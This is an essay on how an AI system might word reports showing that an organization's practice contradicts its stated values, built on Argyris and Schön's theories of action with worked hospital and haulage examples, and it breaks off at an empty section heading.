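# How an AI should word findings that an organization's practice contradicts its stated values

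## Stated values, actual practice and why the gap is hard to discuss

In a discrepancy report, the writer tells an organization that its practice departs from one of its stated values. Auditors and consultants write such reports, and frustrated employees sometimes do too. An AI model may also write one without anyone having planned it. Organizations give AI systems access to policies, messages and decision records for ordinary work, such as summarizing a project or preparing a review. A system that reads both a policy and the related records may find that the records contradict the policy.

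Suppose a hospital group promises in its code of conduct that nobody will suffer for raising a safety concern. A manager asks the AI to summarize a year of shift planning. The rosters show that seven of the nine nurses who raised concerns lost their usual shifts within a month of doing so, and in one message a supervisor complains that one of the seven "isn't a team player". The pattern may have an innocent cause, such as a shift change across the whole ward that month. The AI still has to tell the manager something, and the supervisor will probably read it.

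Much of the thinking about how to word such a finding goes back to Chris Argyris (1923–2013), an American business theorist who taught at Yale and Harvard, and his collaborator Donald Schön. Argyris thought better records alone would not settle the matter. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) describes the top managers of a large newspaper, who treated one another as rivals. Most of them insisted that a clear structure and a tighter financial information system would end the rivalry. Argyris doubted this but helped them find technical advice. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new financial system. The managers who had argued most strongly against working on the rivalry admitted that the system had made anyone less likely to deal with it.

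He concluded that people correct an error when they know about it and correcting it threatens them little, or when hiding it would threaten them more. An AI that reads the whole archive changes what people know, but it doesn't make correcting the error any less threatening.

### Two theories of action

Argyris and Schön held that each person has two theories of action, meaning sets of rules about what to do in which situation. The espoused theory consists of the values and rules people say guide their actions, and an interviewer can learn it by asking. The theory-in-use consists of the values and rules that would explain what people actually do, so an observer has to infer it from their behaviour. In the hospital group, the code of conduct is espoused theory. The theory-in-use might include a rule like "people who make trouble get the worse shifts", if the rosters confirm that pattern.

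This is a stronger claim than that people don't practise what they preach. Anderson, in *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*, stresses that the gap is between two theories, not between a theory and stray behaviour. She retells Argyris's case of a management consultant who said that if he disagreed with a client, he would state his understanding of the disagreement and then agree with the client on what data would settle it. A recording of him in that situation showed him pressing his own view and dismissing the client's. Argyris refused to call this a lapse. He argued that people design their actions and are responsible for the design, even when they don't realise that it differs from the one they would describe.

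Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, gave two reasons why people don't notice the gap between their stated values and their practice. Practised reasoning is automatic, like any other skill, so people examine it only when something goes wrong. Even then, others help to hide the problem. Subordinates play down the boss's error, or correct it so gently that he may never learn he made one.

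Argyris's main evidence came from an exercise in which he gave executives a few sentences that a senior manager, Y, had spoken to X, an older officer whose work had fallen below standard. In one group, the fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation judged Y blunt, insensitive and uninterested in X's side of the story. They then wrote out what they would say to Y. Five stated their verdict outright, and ten began by leading him towards it with questions, an approach Argyris called easing-in. None of them checked the verdict with Y, so they treated him much as they had blamed him for treating X. When Argyris pointed out that calling Y blunt and insensitive was itself blunt and insensitive, they were surprised and did not believe it. He reported the same result from 27 groups, slightly under 1,000 people.

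Argyris used this to explain why people take such findings as accusations. He reasoned that nobody knowingly makes an error, so telling a man who thinks he knows what he is doing that he was insensitive implies that he meant to be. A discrepancy report has the same effect, but more strongly, because it brings in the reader's own values. The hospital supervisor may sincerely believe that he protects staff who speak up. If he is told that the rosters contradict the code, he can conclude that the writer thinks him a hypocrite, or too inept to notice what he has been doing for a year, even if the report uses neither word.

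### Model I and Model II

Although espoused theories vary widely from person to person, Argyris claimed that theories-in-use hardly vary once a problem becomes embarrassing or threatening. He called the common theory-in-use Model I and proposed an alternative, Model II, which he thought people could learn.

| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Governing values | Stay in control; win and do not lose; suppress negative feelings; appear rational | Valid information; free and informed choice; commitment to that choice, with shared responsibility for checking the results |
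| Typical conduct | Judge people without giving examples; treat one's own view as obvious; leave embarrassing facts unsaid | Give the data behind a judgment; bring conflicting views into the open; ask others to test one's view |
| Expected results | Defensive relationships, little public testing of ideas, errors that grow | Less defensiveness, and more chance that people question the values behind a decision |

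"Rational" in the left-hand column means only that people set clear objectives and then judge their behaviour by whether they met them, as Argyris explained in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*. The purpose of all four Model I values is to avoid embarrassment, threat and feeling vulnerable or incompetent.

A person acting on Model II argues for a position and invites others to challenge it. Model II does not mean simply being nice or letting others decide. Anderson points out that handing over all control is as one-sided as seizing it. Argyris did not want people to drop Model I altogether, since he thought it worked well enough for routine matters that threaten no one.

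Argyris found that most people espouse something like Model II but act on Model I. According to *Chris Argyris*, an overview on the education site infed, he or his associates did the great majority of the research on the two models. Anderson, writing in a 1994 thesis, knew of no one else who had tested Argyris's predictions about Model I. The pattern in the X and Y exercise is easy to recognize, but the claim that nearly everybody shares one theory-in-use deserves more doubt because it rests on one group's interpretation of its own tapes and written cases.

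### How defensive reasoning closes on itself

Defensive reasoning means keeping premises and inferences private and untested to avoid embarrassment or threat. In *An Interview with Chris Argyris*, published in strategy+business, Argyris gives the example of a subordinate who disagrees with the boss and says nothing.

The subordinate assumes, without saying so, that his boss does not take disagreement well. His evidence is that the boss once got upset over some other matter. From that he infers that speaking up could get him fired. He could test the inference by raising a small disagreement and watching what happens, but he thinks that would make things worse. If asked how he knows he is right, he will usually say that he has tested it, though only in private, and that he knows the man. Argyris called this self-referential logic, because the subordinate checks the claim with the same reasoning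 that produced it. If his silence later does damage, he can blame the boss for making honesty impossible.

The boss may be caught in the same cycle. He worries that an employee will take criticism badly, so he raises it indirectly. The employee senses that he is holding something back and becomes guarded, which the boss takes as evidence that he was right to be cautious.

Argyris gave three reasons why people in this position do not test their beliefs. They think the beliefs are obviously true. They expect the other person to be defensive, so asking seems pointless. And a test might prove them wrong, in which case they would lose control and stir up the bad feelings they are supposed to suppress under Model I.

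Argyris documented the blaming of others most fully. The manager of a consulting team believed that his people had given a client less than the firm had promised. He called a meeting, brought in an outside consultant whom the team trusted, had the session taped and said that any subject could be discussed, including his own behaviour. For about three hours the team criticized him, and he conceded one mistake after another. When he asked whether they had made any, they answered that the clients had been arrogant and their managers unavailable. The best suggestion anyone offered was to "promise less" next time. Argyris allowed that the complaints about the clients might well have been true, but he objected that nobody offered evidence for them and that the team repeated them more vehemently when someone pointed this out. The manager had done little to provoke this reaction, since he was friendly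 and had admitted his own mistakes first.

At another consulting firm, employees protested after management dismissed six colleagues for poor performance. The chief executive answered each charge with facts and kept asking for evidence that contradicted those facts, but the protesters only repeated the charges. Argyris then wrote down rules that would explain their behaviour. One was to state criticism in a form that prevents others from checking it. The protesters found the rules abhorrent but, by his account, almost always followed them while defending themselves.

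That last step is questionable, because if agreement and angry denial both confirm the diagnosis, no reply can count against it. An AI that dismissed the supervisor's objections as defensive would itself be reasoning defensively in Argyris's sense, and it might miss the fact that the whole ward had changed shifts.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

An organization can respond to a discrepancy report without resolving the discrepancy. Argyris's standard illustration is a thermostat. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit is engaged in single-loop learning. If it could also ask why it was set to 68 degrees, and whether another setting would heat the room more economically, it would be engaged in double-loop learning. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schön describe single-loop learning as changing strategies,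 or the assumptions behind them, without changing the values of the theory-in-use. Double-loop learning changes those values as well.

Argyris and Schön described a chemical firm that set up a research division to help the firm grow. The division produced inventions that the firm could exploit only by moving into consumer goods, a business it did not know, and this conflicted with another of the firm's norms, that its affairs should be predictable. Making the division more efficient made the conflict worse. The managers could fight until the stronger side won, which Argyris and Schön did not consider learning, or they could ask why they held each norm and what it was worth to them.

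The hospital group has a similar choice. It can circulate the code again and add a form for reporting concerns, which is single-loop learning and may be enough. Or it can try double-loop learning by asking what the purpose of its shift planning has been in practice (quiet wards, perhaps) and whether it wants that more than it wants to hear about dangers to patients. Argyris and Schön were clear that double-loop learning can lead to worse values than before, and that people have to judge the result separately.

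### Undiscussability

Organizations find questions of that second sort the hardest to raise. A subject is undiscussable when people cannot raise it and cannot say that it is off limits. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, showed how a mixed message makes a subject undiscussable: "Mary, you run this department but check with Joe when you make tough decisions." The message contradicts itself, but the speaker acts as if it did not. For that to work, nobody may mention the contradiction or say that it is off limits. The second ban follows from the first because, as Argyris observed, people who announce a deception fail to deceive.

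Employees who see through the arrangement then face a double bind, because telling the truth stirs up further problems and keeping quiet means knowingly living dishonestly. Argyris counted whistle-blowers among these employees. Most of the people he studied came to feel helpless, then cynical, and blamed the organization.

Some subjects are undiscussable even though everybody privately understands them. Toegel and Barsoux (2019), in *It's time to tackle your team's undiscussables*, give the example of engineers at the blood-testing company Theranos, who knew that their device did not work but could not say so. They call this a gap between thinking and saying. The other three gaps they describe are between saying and meaning, feeling and naming, and doing and knowing. Argyris's unaware executives seem closest to the last.

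Undiscussability affects an AI that works from documents well before it words a finding, because people leave out or soften what they cannot discuss. Argyris mentioned a company whose managers, at every level, "rounded out" the sentences in their reports to avoid upsetting the top too much and to cover themselves. Lower-level managers had known of the underlying error for several years before it cost millions of dollars and closed major facilities, but an AI reading the reports would have seen the softened wording.

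### The highfliers

A case from the interview in strategy+business illustrates most of these points. The chief executive of a very large organization had decided that it was too rigid and hired a consulting firm to diagnose its culture. The consultants interviewed 200 "highfliers", promising younger managers around the world, who condemned the company for rewarding cover-ups instead of risk-taking. They meant cover-ups of difficulties between people, not falsified accounts, and they wanted them to stop.

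As a result of the study, the company promoted a number of the highfliers to report directly to the head of its largest group. He also held the title of chief executive and, in Argyris's judgment, had learned Model II and practised it. At a meeting with them, he gave a presentation and asked Argyris what he thought of it. Argyris said that he did not find it particularly compelling, and explained why. During the break, one of the highfliers, among the most adamant about openness, took Argyris aside and told him that this had not been a humane thing to do to a man under such pressure. Argyris asked what had kept him from saying so in the meeting, where it would have supported his boss publicly. The highflier answered that this was the culture, the way they had always done things.

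Argyris thought the man had gone straight back to doing what he condemned, for the sake of courtesy, without knowing it. Argyris is the only witness, and he was the person being criticized. Speaking privately during the break was also only a mild cover-up, since the man did tell the person concerned what he thought. He withheld it from the group and from his boss, who might have replied that he would rather hear about weak reasoning in the meeting than somewhere else. The case is awkward for anyone writing a discrepancy report, because the man had accepted the finding about cover-ups before the meeting began, and it did not help him recognize one of his own.

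People who disagree about why he waited for the break will also disagree about how to word such a report. Argyris thought the man lacked a skill, and on his view the writer should show the evidence, state the inference and invite the reader to refute it. A second view is that such criticism threatens people, so the writer has to reduce the threat before giving the criticism. A third view is that, as a newly promoted manager, he was sensibly looking after himself, and that no wording will protect a finding that threatens somebody's interests.

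## First view: show the evidence, state the inference and invite rebuttal

Argyris thought wording could get past defensive reasoning because people want to be good at what they do. He wrote that they work hard to achieve what they intend, and that their self-esteem depends on behaving consistently and performing well. That is why it hurts a manager to learn that her practice contradicts her stated values. It also gives her a reason to fix the contradiction once she can see it for herself.

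Suppose a haulage company states that it puts "safety before schedule". Its lorries carry a device that warns the dispatcher when a driver shows signs of fatigue. The operations director asks an AI to summarize the first quarter's dispatches, and the AI finds 200 with a fatigue warning before departure. Of those, 164 left on time. A penalty for lateness applied to 120 of the 200, and 114 of these left on time (95%). Of the 80 dispatches with no penalty, 50 left on time (62.5%).

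If the AI gives the director the figures and the dispatch numbers, she can do more than accept or dispute a verdict that management puts money before safety. She can also pull the records, look for a mistake and ring the depot, which is work she is good at. Argyris pointed out that managers already reason this way about strategy and finance. They collect valid data, test their inferences and save their toughest questions for the conclusions. He called this "tough reasoning" and wanted them to apply it to their own behaviour.

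He also doubted that tact spares anyone. The chief executive of one consulting company, whose four department heads competed with one another, wrote a script for a meeting with them and, beside it, the thoughts he would keep to himself. Instead of holding the meeting, he went through the script with them. Many of his private judgments turned out to be wrong, which he had never discovered because he had never voiced them. The four had already sensed much of what he was hiding, and that he was hiding it. If an AI only hints at its finding, the director may notice that it is holding something back, and nobody can correct a judgment that it has not stated.

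Argyris reported some successes. By his account, the chief executive who answered angry employees with facts calmed the dissatisfaction, and most of those present took his conduct as a sign that the company meant what it said about participation. At the firm whose consultants had spent three hours blaming other people, teams later learned to ask one another for examples. In a conversation that Argyris put together from those later sessions, a manager asks what the "arrogant" clients said and did, and is told that one of them had asked a consultant whether he had ever met a payroll.

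Neither case tested the wording, since nobody tried a different one for comparison. In both cases, the person asking for evidence was the boss, so an AI that reports to a director can't count on the same attention.

### The ladder of inference

Argyris used the image of a four-rung ladder to explain how people get from evidence to a verdict without noticing the steps. The lowest rung is directly observable data, such as the words somebody spoke. The second is the meaning that people in the same culture would take from those words, the third is the meaning that a listener imposes through his own theory-in-use, and the top rung is a researcher's concepts.

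In the exercise about Y and X, Y's sentence "your performance is not up to standard" is on the lowest rung. Anybody would take it to mean that the performance was unacceptable. "Y is insensitive" is a rung higher, but the executives thought they were describing what Y had done. Argyris's explanation was that a word like "insensitive" covers many different sentences and that people learn such words young, so the words seem concrete and obvious.

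The haulier's records lead up the same ladder:

| Rung | In the haulier's case | What the director could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observable data | "Fatigue warning 05:42. Departed 06:00, on schedule. Late penalty: yes", and 199 other entries | Whether the entries are accurate |
| Shared meaning | A lorry left on schedule after a warning that its driver might be tired | Whether the same driver was still at the wheel |
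| The reader's own explanation | Dispatchers give the penalty more weight than the warning | Whether something else explains the pattern |
| The analyst's concept | The company's theory-in-use is to act on fatigue warnings mainly when delay costs nothing | Whether that rule fits the next quarter's dispatches |

It is easy to make an inference here without noticing. The log shows a warning, a lorry and a time. A reader who pictures a tired man driving out of the yard has assumed that the driver stayed the same, but the dispatcher may have replaced him with a fresh one.

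Argyris worked mostly with conversations, whereas an AI works mostly with records. The Systems Thinker's *The Ladder of Inference* counts marketing statistics and accounting reports as directly observable data, along with tone of voice and body movement. That classification is useful to an AI but a little generous, because records and the figures drawn from them depend on people's and the AI's choices. Someone chose what to enter as a departure time, or set up a device to record it, and the AI arrived at the figure of 95% only because it chose to sort the loads by penalty.

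The Systems Thinker's version of the ladder gives this its own rung, called selecting data. In its example, Karen pauses and then says of your suggestion, "That sounds like a rational approach." You notice the pause and the word "rational", infer that she has doubts, decide that she is uncomfortable with conflict, and stop offering suggestions. An AI can do the same with a spreadsheet. It might sort the 200 dispatches by depot, hour, customer and forty other things, and report only the widest gap. Among that many comparisons, a few will usually show a sizeable gap by chance. The gap in the haulier's case is too wide to put down to chance, which would produce it less than once in a million times if the dispatches are independent, but the director can't judge this unless the AI tells her what other comparisons it made.

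*The Ladder of Inference*, a handout on University College Dublin's website, describes a narrator whose inferences lead from observable data to plotting against a colleague called Larry. Other people can see only the data at the bottom of the ladder and the decision to act at the top. A discrepancy report that contains only a log and an accusation also leaves out the reasoning that connects them.

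Argyris's remedy was to fill it in. He gave four rules for a message that might threaten its recipient:

1. Give the data, and check whether the recipient agrees with them.
2. State the meaning you took from the data, and ask for confirmation.
3. State your judgment in a way that shows why the consequences followed from the action, without implying that anybody intended them.
4. Encourage people to say what they think and feel about the process.

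He wrote that there is nothing ineffective about communicating a negative judgment if it is valid. The trouble starts when people deliver the judgment in the same way they are condemning, as the executives did when they bluntly criticized Y for being blunt.

These rules can be abused. A consultant could get Y to confirm his words and their plain meaning, and only then accuse Y of insensitivity, a charge the consultant had been holding back. Argyris called this "more of a trick than a helpful strategy". An AI would be doing the same if it asked the director to confirm the counts and only afterwards revealed how it meant to use them. In conversation, a speaker can stop at each rung and wait for an answer, but a written report presents all the rungs at once, so the AI has to separate them clearly enough that the director can agree with the counts and still reject the explanation.

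### Advocacy-inquiry and its rubric

Advocacy-inquiry is a way of wording feedback that follows these rules. The speaker states an observation and her view of it, then asks the other person for his. Medical educators adopted the technique in 2006 for debriefing, the discussion that follows a simulated emergency. Buléon, Szyld and colleagues (2025), in *The Advocacy-Inquiry Rubric (AIR)*, divide it into five parts and describe good and poor performance of each. They surveyed 39 experts anonymously in four rounds. The experts' 871 suggestions were reduced to 119 descriptions, and the later rounds cut these to six of good performance and six of poor performance for each part. The table condenses them.

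| Part | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Preview: say what the conversation is about | Names the topic; uses simple words; stays neutral; is specific; asks permission; is brief | Threatening words; no preview at all; singling people out; a misleading preview; assumptions; a judgment, perhaps a hidden one |
| Observation: say what you saw or heard | Describes concrete actions; owns the observation ("I saw"); keeps to particular events; leaves out judgment and inference; connects with the preview and the point of view; admits what the speaker did not see clearly | No observation; accusation; vagueness; criticism; presenting the observation as "the truth"; ascribing motives, feelings or thoughts |
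| Point of view: say what you make of it | States the judgment honestly; owns it, with humility; shows respect and curiosity; explains how the action led to its consequences; connects with the observation; treats the difficulty as normal where it is | Blame or humiliation; condemnation; no point of view; a view that is cloaked or sugar-coated; certainty that shuts out other views; ascribing motives |
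| Inquiry: ask for the other person's view | Open question; free of judgment and solutions; asks for the person's reasoning; follows from what came before; short; curious | Yes/no or leading question; condemnation; a quiz; certainty; "guess what I am thinking"; assumptions inside the question |
| Listen: take in the answer | Lets the person finish; encourages; paraphrases; listens to understand; allows silence; checks own understanding | Interrupting; a contemptuous tone; arguing the person down; lecturing; dismissing concerns; correcting the person's own account of his thoughts |

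Unlike ordinary tact, this technique rules out sugar-coating as well as accusation. The experts regarded admitting what one did not see clearly as the most advanced of the six observation skills, and it received the least support (84% voted to keep it). For an AI that works from incomplete records, this skill should come first.

Some of the experts listed invoking policies or higher authority without giving a rationale, or in a way that seems to force compliance, as a fault. The experts later dropped this suggestion, but it should be restored for discrepancy reports, because a report that quotes "safety before schedule" at a dispatcher can easily have this fault.

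The rubric records what teachers of the technique agree is good practice. Buléon and colleagues recruited the panel through the worldwide network of a Boston simulation centre that teaches the technique, and seven of the authors sat on the panel. Trained raters agreed well when they scored recordings with a simplified version of the rubric (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the recordings came from a single course. Buléon and colleagues have no direct evidence that people learn more from conversations that score well.

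The advice on listening is also hard to apply to a written report, since most of it assumes two people in a room. In a report, the AI can only promise that somebody will listen. When a reply arrives, the AI has to keep that promise by restating the objection and checking that it has understood before answering.

An AI's position is closer to that of infection specialists who review colleagues' antibiotic prescriptions, often from the patient's chart alone. *How to disagree better* (Castillo, Chan and colleagues, 2023) advises these specialists to point out the discrepancy between the patient's condition and the prescription, then ask an open question, without assuming what happened, why, or who made the decision. The prescriber may know of a symptom that nobody wrote down. The paper also recommends pausing after the question, because a colleague who sees the mismatch will sometimes correct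 it unprompted.

Their next two steps are less suitable. The specialist identifies the colleague's error in reasoning and then teaches him the right answer. That is reasonable when the specialist knows more about antibiotics, but it treats the colleague's answer only as evidence of what he got wrong. An AI that treated the director's reply this way would ask about the missing facts but not let them change its conclusion.

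Even people who write about good questions find them hard to ask. Bowker, Younger and Thomson (2026), in *How would Socrates debrief?*, warn against questions that lead people to a set answer. Yet one of their sample questions describes a medical team that accepted a diagnosis of sepsis despite contradictory findings, and asks what led to "this collective certainty". The team may have seriously doubted the diagnosis but treated the patient for sepsis because waiting was more dangerous. By the rubric's standard, the question contains an assumption about what the team was thinking.

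### Two reports on the haulier

A Model I report to the operations director might read:

> Management puts money before safety. Dispatchers routinely ignore fatigue warnings when a late penalty is at stake. This makes a mockery of "safety before schedule". All dispatchers should repeat their safety training without delay.

A Model II report on the same records might read:

> This note compares departures after fatigue warnings with the company's rule "safety before schedule". Between 1 January and 31 March I found 200 dispatches with a fatigue warning before departure, and in 164 of them the lorry left on time. Where a late penalty applied, 114 of 120 left on time (95%). Where none applied, 50 of 80 did (62.5%). The attached list gives every dispatch number, and a second sheet shows the other ways I sorted them. The log does not show who drove, how severe the warning was, or what the dispatcher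 and driver said by phone. I think practice departed from the rule, because most lorries left on schedule after a warning, and a larger share did so when lateness cost money. I could be wrong about either. Dispatchers may have checked that these drivers were fit to leave, in which case I am wrong about the warnings. I am also wrong about the penalties if 39 of the 114 lorries had a replacement driver and no lorry in the other group did, because the share that left on time with the original driver would then be the same in both groups. What happened between the warning and the departure on these trips? Anyone in dispatch can reply to Ms Shaw in compliance by 30 April. I will check the figures against any record you send, and she will circulate the corrected note with your replies.

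The Model I report opens with its verdict, whereas the Model II report opens with its topic and the rule at issue, so the director knows what is coming. The AI's judgment follows in the third paragraph. An AI that was easing in might instead ask her how she thinks dispatchers handle a warning when a customer is waiting, and keep asking until she arrived at the answer it had in mind. In his exercise, Argyris imagined that such questions would leave Y wondering what the questioner was driving at.

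This view replaces "Dispatchers routinely ignore fatigue warnings" with a set of counts. "Ignore" is a claim about what a dispatcher was thinking, and he may have read the warning, phoned the driver and decided the driver was fit to go. The sentence also leaves out the 50 lorries that left on time with no penalty at stake, which don't fit the explanation that money was the motive. A director who found them herself would have good reason to distrust the rest of the report.

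In the Model II report, the Model I phrase "makes a mockery" becomes "I think practice departed from the rule". This is still a serious criticism, but the reasons follow immediately, so she can dispute them one at a time. A question also replaces the order for training, since training would waste everyone's time if the dispatchers had been finding replacement drivers all along.

The remaining lines of the Model II report cover what is missing from the log, what would prove the AI wrong and how to reply. They have no counterpart in the Model I report and make the Model II report several times longer. Argyris reported that moderately competent people took no longer with Model II than with Model I in role-plays. But he was timing conversations, and a busy director may well prefer four sentences to four paragraphs. It helps to put the dispatch list in an attachment.

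A Model I report can also be polite. The sentence "Some departures may merit a closer look in the light of our safety values" contains no accusation, but it hides the judgment and gives the director nothing to check.

The Model II phrases don't guarantee anything either. Argyris warned that people who learn the new skills but still want to win will use them as gimmicks, and he trusted that others would find them out. If an AI added "I could be wrong" to every report, nobody would read the phrase after a month. To check whether its wording is a gimmick, an AI can ask whether the wording would still work if the reader knew the reason for it. Argyris made a similar point about research on mass communication, which advised giving an unsophisticated audience only one side of an issue. He pointed out that the advice works only if nobody tells the audience why it is hearing one side. An AI could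 tell the director, "I gave you the dispatch numbers so that you could check my count," without undermining its report, but it could hardly tell her, "I asked you questions so that you would think the conclusion was yours."

### What makes the finding testable

A finding is testable when the reader can check the data, follow each step from the data to the conclusion, see which other explanations the writer considered, and know in advance what result would refute it. The haulier's director needs all of this because the records fit several explanations.

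Suppose the company's tachograph records, which show who was driving, show that a fresh replacement driver took 39 of the 114 penalty loads that left on time and none of the other 50. Then the driver who triggered the warning left on time in 75 of 120 cases where a penalty applied, or 62.5%, exactly the rate for loads without a penalty.

Replacing the driver is a way of acting on the warning, so the 39 trips where dispatchers did this belong in the calculation. Excluding them would leave 75 of 81, or 93%, and keep most of the difference. Where a penalty applied, dispatchers replaced 39 drivers and sent 6 lorries out late, which makes 45 of 120 trips, or 37.5%. Where none applied, they replaced nobody and sent 30 of 80 lorries out late, also 37.5%. If the late departures were also responses to the warnings, dispatchers acted on warnings equally often in both groups but used a different method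 when lateness carried a penalty.

The figure of 39 is correct only if the group without penalties had no replacement drivers. Each replacement in that group would add one and a half to the number needed among the penalty loads to close the gap, so ten would raise the figure from 39 to 54. The AI should state this condition, because otherwise the director may find 39 replacement drivers and think the matter is settled.

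Even then, only the claim about penalties would be refuted. In 125 of the 200 cases, a driver with a fatigue warning would still have left on schedule, and the company would still have to explain how that fits "safety before schedule". The Model II report therefore states, for each claim separately, what result would refute it.

The severity of the warnings could explain the gap just as completely. Suppose the device gives mild and severe warnings, and that dispatchers let every lorry with a mild warning leave on time and a quarter of those with a severe one, whatever the contract says. If 112 of the 120 penalty loads had mild warnings, 112 plus 2 would leave on time, which makes 114. If the other 80 loads were split evenly, 40 plus 10 would leave on time, which makes 50. Those are the figures in the log, and on this story no dispatcher ever looked at the penalty clause. (The director might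 then want to ask about the 12 lorries that left on time after a severe warning.)

The log lacks the columns needed to distinguish between these explanations. If it has no field for replacement drivers, the lack of a recorded replacement is not evidence that the original driver went. An AI should name the record that would settle the question, if it knows of one, and say whether it has looked for it.

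Stating beforehand what result would refute the finding commits both parties to that test. The AI can't respond to contrary tachograph records by finding a new reason for the same conclusion, and the director can't dismiss the finding by vaguely citing circumstances.

Argyris usually tested a finding by asking the people concerned. He drew a map of the defensive habits among the directors of a consulting firm and showed it to them, and they confirmed it after making a few changes. Their agreement is some evidence that the map was accurate, but they had hired him, and people sometimes agree with an account because it is flattering or because they want to move on to the next item. Denial is no more conclusive. Dick and Dalmau, in *Argyris and Schön*, had expected people to agree at least on what somebody had done, and were surprised how often they did not, partly because people observe their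 own behaviour badly. If the director replies that dispatchers always swap a tired driver, her reply is useful to the AI, and the next step is for them both to check the tachograph records.

### What a real invitation to rebut needs

The invitation to rebut the finding has to come with access to the data. A director who receives percentages without dispatch numbers can only say that the percentages don't sound right. The dispatchers need access too, because the finding is about them and they know what happened on the night. Fatigue warnings are sensitive personal information, so the list should identify dispatches but leave out drivers' names, which an authorized person should be able to look up.

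The AI should also state how people can reply to the finding. "Feedback welcome" at the end of its summary is of little use, because the session that produced the summary may be over before anyone reads it. Someone in the company has to receive objections, pass them to the AI or an analyst, and make sure any correction reaches everyone who saw the original. Auditors have long done something similar. *Reporting Standards for Financial Audits*, from an older edition of the U.S. Government Accountability Office's government auditing standards, has a separate standard on reporting the views of responsible officials. Publishing a reply lets later readers weigh the objection themselves, even if the writer rejected it.

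The AI must then revise the finding if it receives evidence against it, and only then. The replacement drivers or a faulty clock at one depot would count as evidence, but the director's rank, her annoyance or the third repetition of an objection the AI has already checked would not. If the AI gave way whenever someone contradicted it, people could easily remove findings just by objecting to them. When the AI does change a finding, it should record the original claim, the objection and the reason for the change.

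Some people feel freer than others to accept such an invitation. Bowker and colleagues suggest asking, "Does that match your experience?", which is a good question, but they also cite research that found Socratic questioning caused more stress to learners from Confucian-heritage cultures than to their Western peers. Rank probably matters at least as much. A junior dispatcher who knows that the director asked for the report will hesitate to write that she once told him to get the lorries out, so he needs to be able to reply in private.

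Argyris described an invitation that worked. Two camps in a firm were fighting over a new organizational structure, and several executives laid out for both sides the untested beliefs each held about the other. They asked whether their account made sense and whether the others would help examine it. One man feared that they would come to blows, but the group produced a joint plan and carried it out faster than the middle managers had expected.

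However, those executives had already done the X and Y exercise and knew from experience how easily they reasoned defensively. Argyris thought that learning Model II takes about as long as learning to play a decent game of tennis, and that senior managers have to learn it first. The haulier's director has had no such training, so she will read a Model II report with Model I habits and may take "I could be wrong" as weakness or the request for evidence as a trap. This seems the most serious doubt about applying the first view to an AI, which will usually be sending a single document to untrained people.

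### What an AI should not infer

Above all, an AI should not infer motives. Dick and Dalmau describe a workshop at which school principals had to name a common failing of principals that they sometimes committed themselves. They willingly did so, and analysed the behaviour and its consequences. Then the workshop leaders suggested that the values behind it often seemed to include winning and avoiding honest confrontation. "A near riot developed." The principals could not bear the suggestion that their motives were different from the ones they professed.

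This is partly because people tend to judge themselves by their intentions and others by the results, as Dick and Dalmau observe. A dispatcher who meant to keep a hospital supplied will not recognize himself in a sentence that says he acted for money. The writer is also likely to be wrong about the motive. Dick and Dalmau add that when somebody behaves unexpectedly, people rarely question their expectation and instead conclude that the person is up to something. An AI that expects every warning to delay a lorry may look for a motive when it should ask how often the device gives false alarms.

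This is awkward for Argyris's own theory, because a theory-in-use consists partly of values, and telling people which values explain their conduct sounds much like telling them their motives. Dick and Dalmau compare working out a theory-in-use to working out the grammar of a language from what its speakers say. On that view, the AI can state a rule that fits the behaviour, such as "a fatigue warning rarely delays a lorry when a late penalty applies", and leave open why anyone follows it. The rule conflicts with "safety before schedule" just as much whatever the motive.

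The AI should be equally careful about who was responsible and what they knew. The log covers only what happened at the depot gate, so it does not show that management ordered the departures or knew of them. The claim "management puts money before safety" would therefore blame people who do not appear in the data. The log also doesn't show that any driver was tired, because a warning is only the device's estimate. If nobody replies by 30 April, the AI may report that it received no replies, but not that dispatch agrees.

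Sometimes the records seem to show a motive. Suppose the AI finds a message in which a dispatcher wrote, "Can't afford another late fee, send him." The message belongs in the report because it is directly observable and bears on the finding. The AI should quote it with the date and the messages around it, and ask the dispatcher what he meant.

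## Second view: reduce the threat before giving the criticism

Argyris thought people needed training before they could handle threatening subjects in the Model II way. The haulier's operations director has had none, so on the second view the AI has to write for someone without that training. If the opening lines make her feel accused of hypocrisy, she will read the rest looking for reasons to dismiss it, and the attached dispatch numbers won't help much.

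Argyris's own cases contain some of the best evidence for this view. At the consulting firm that dismissed six people, the staff had helped to design the performance evaluation system and generally liked it because it fitted their values of objectivity and fairness. Within two years, the first unsatisfactory rating had made them unhappy with it. Argyris also surveyed several hundred young consultants and concluded that people who have rarely failed never learn to tolerate the feeling of failure. He wanted to teach such people to reason better. A defender of tact would answer that an AI delivering one report can't teach anybody much, but it can try not to make them feel ashamed.

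### Face and politeness

In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1967) gave the classic account of what criticism threatens. He defined face as the positive social value a person claims through the position others think he has taken in an encounter, and described it as "only on loan to him from society". If information contradicts it, the person may feel ashamed and confused, and may briefly be unable to take part. People who see him lose face may also decide that they needn't consider his feelings in future. Goffman thought the same applied, less intensely, to contact through written statements and work records. A written report is therefore gentler than a reprimand in a meeting, although people can forward it.

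In *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson built a theory of polite speech on this idea. They distinguished positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to be free of other people's demands. Teaching slides from HEC Paris (2023) class criticism as a threat to positive face and commands as a threat to negative face. The Model I report on the haulier threatened both by accusing management of putting money first and then ordering everyone back to training.

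A diagram in the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) shows a speaker's options. She can state the criticism baldly, or state it clearly but soften it with friendliness and solidarity (positive politeness) or deference and restraint (negative politeness). She can also go "off record", with a hint she could deny was criticism, or say nothing. Bald speech suits emergencies. If a driver with a fatigue warning is due to leave in ten minutes, the AI should tell the dispatcher so without adding any thanks.

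*Politeness theory and relational work* (Locher and Watts, 2005) objects that this is a theory of softening threats, not of politeness. It argues that people work out between themselves what counts as polite, and that analysts shouldn't try to predict it. An AI that uses stock courteous phrases also has difficulty predicting what people will find polite. "It might be worth exploring" may sound considerate at head office and evasive at a depot where people speak bluntly.

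### How the devices are supposed to work

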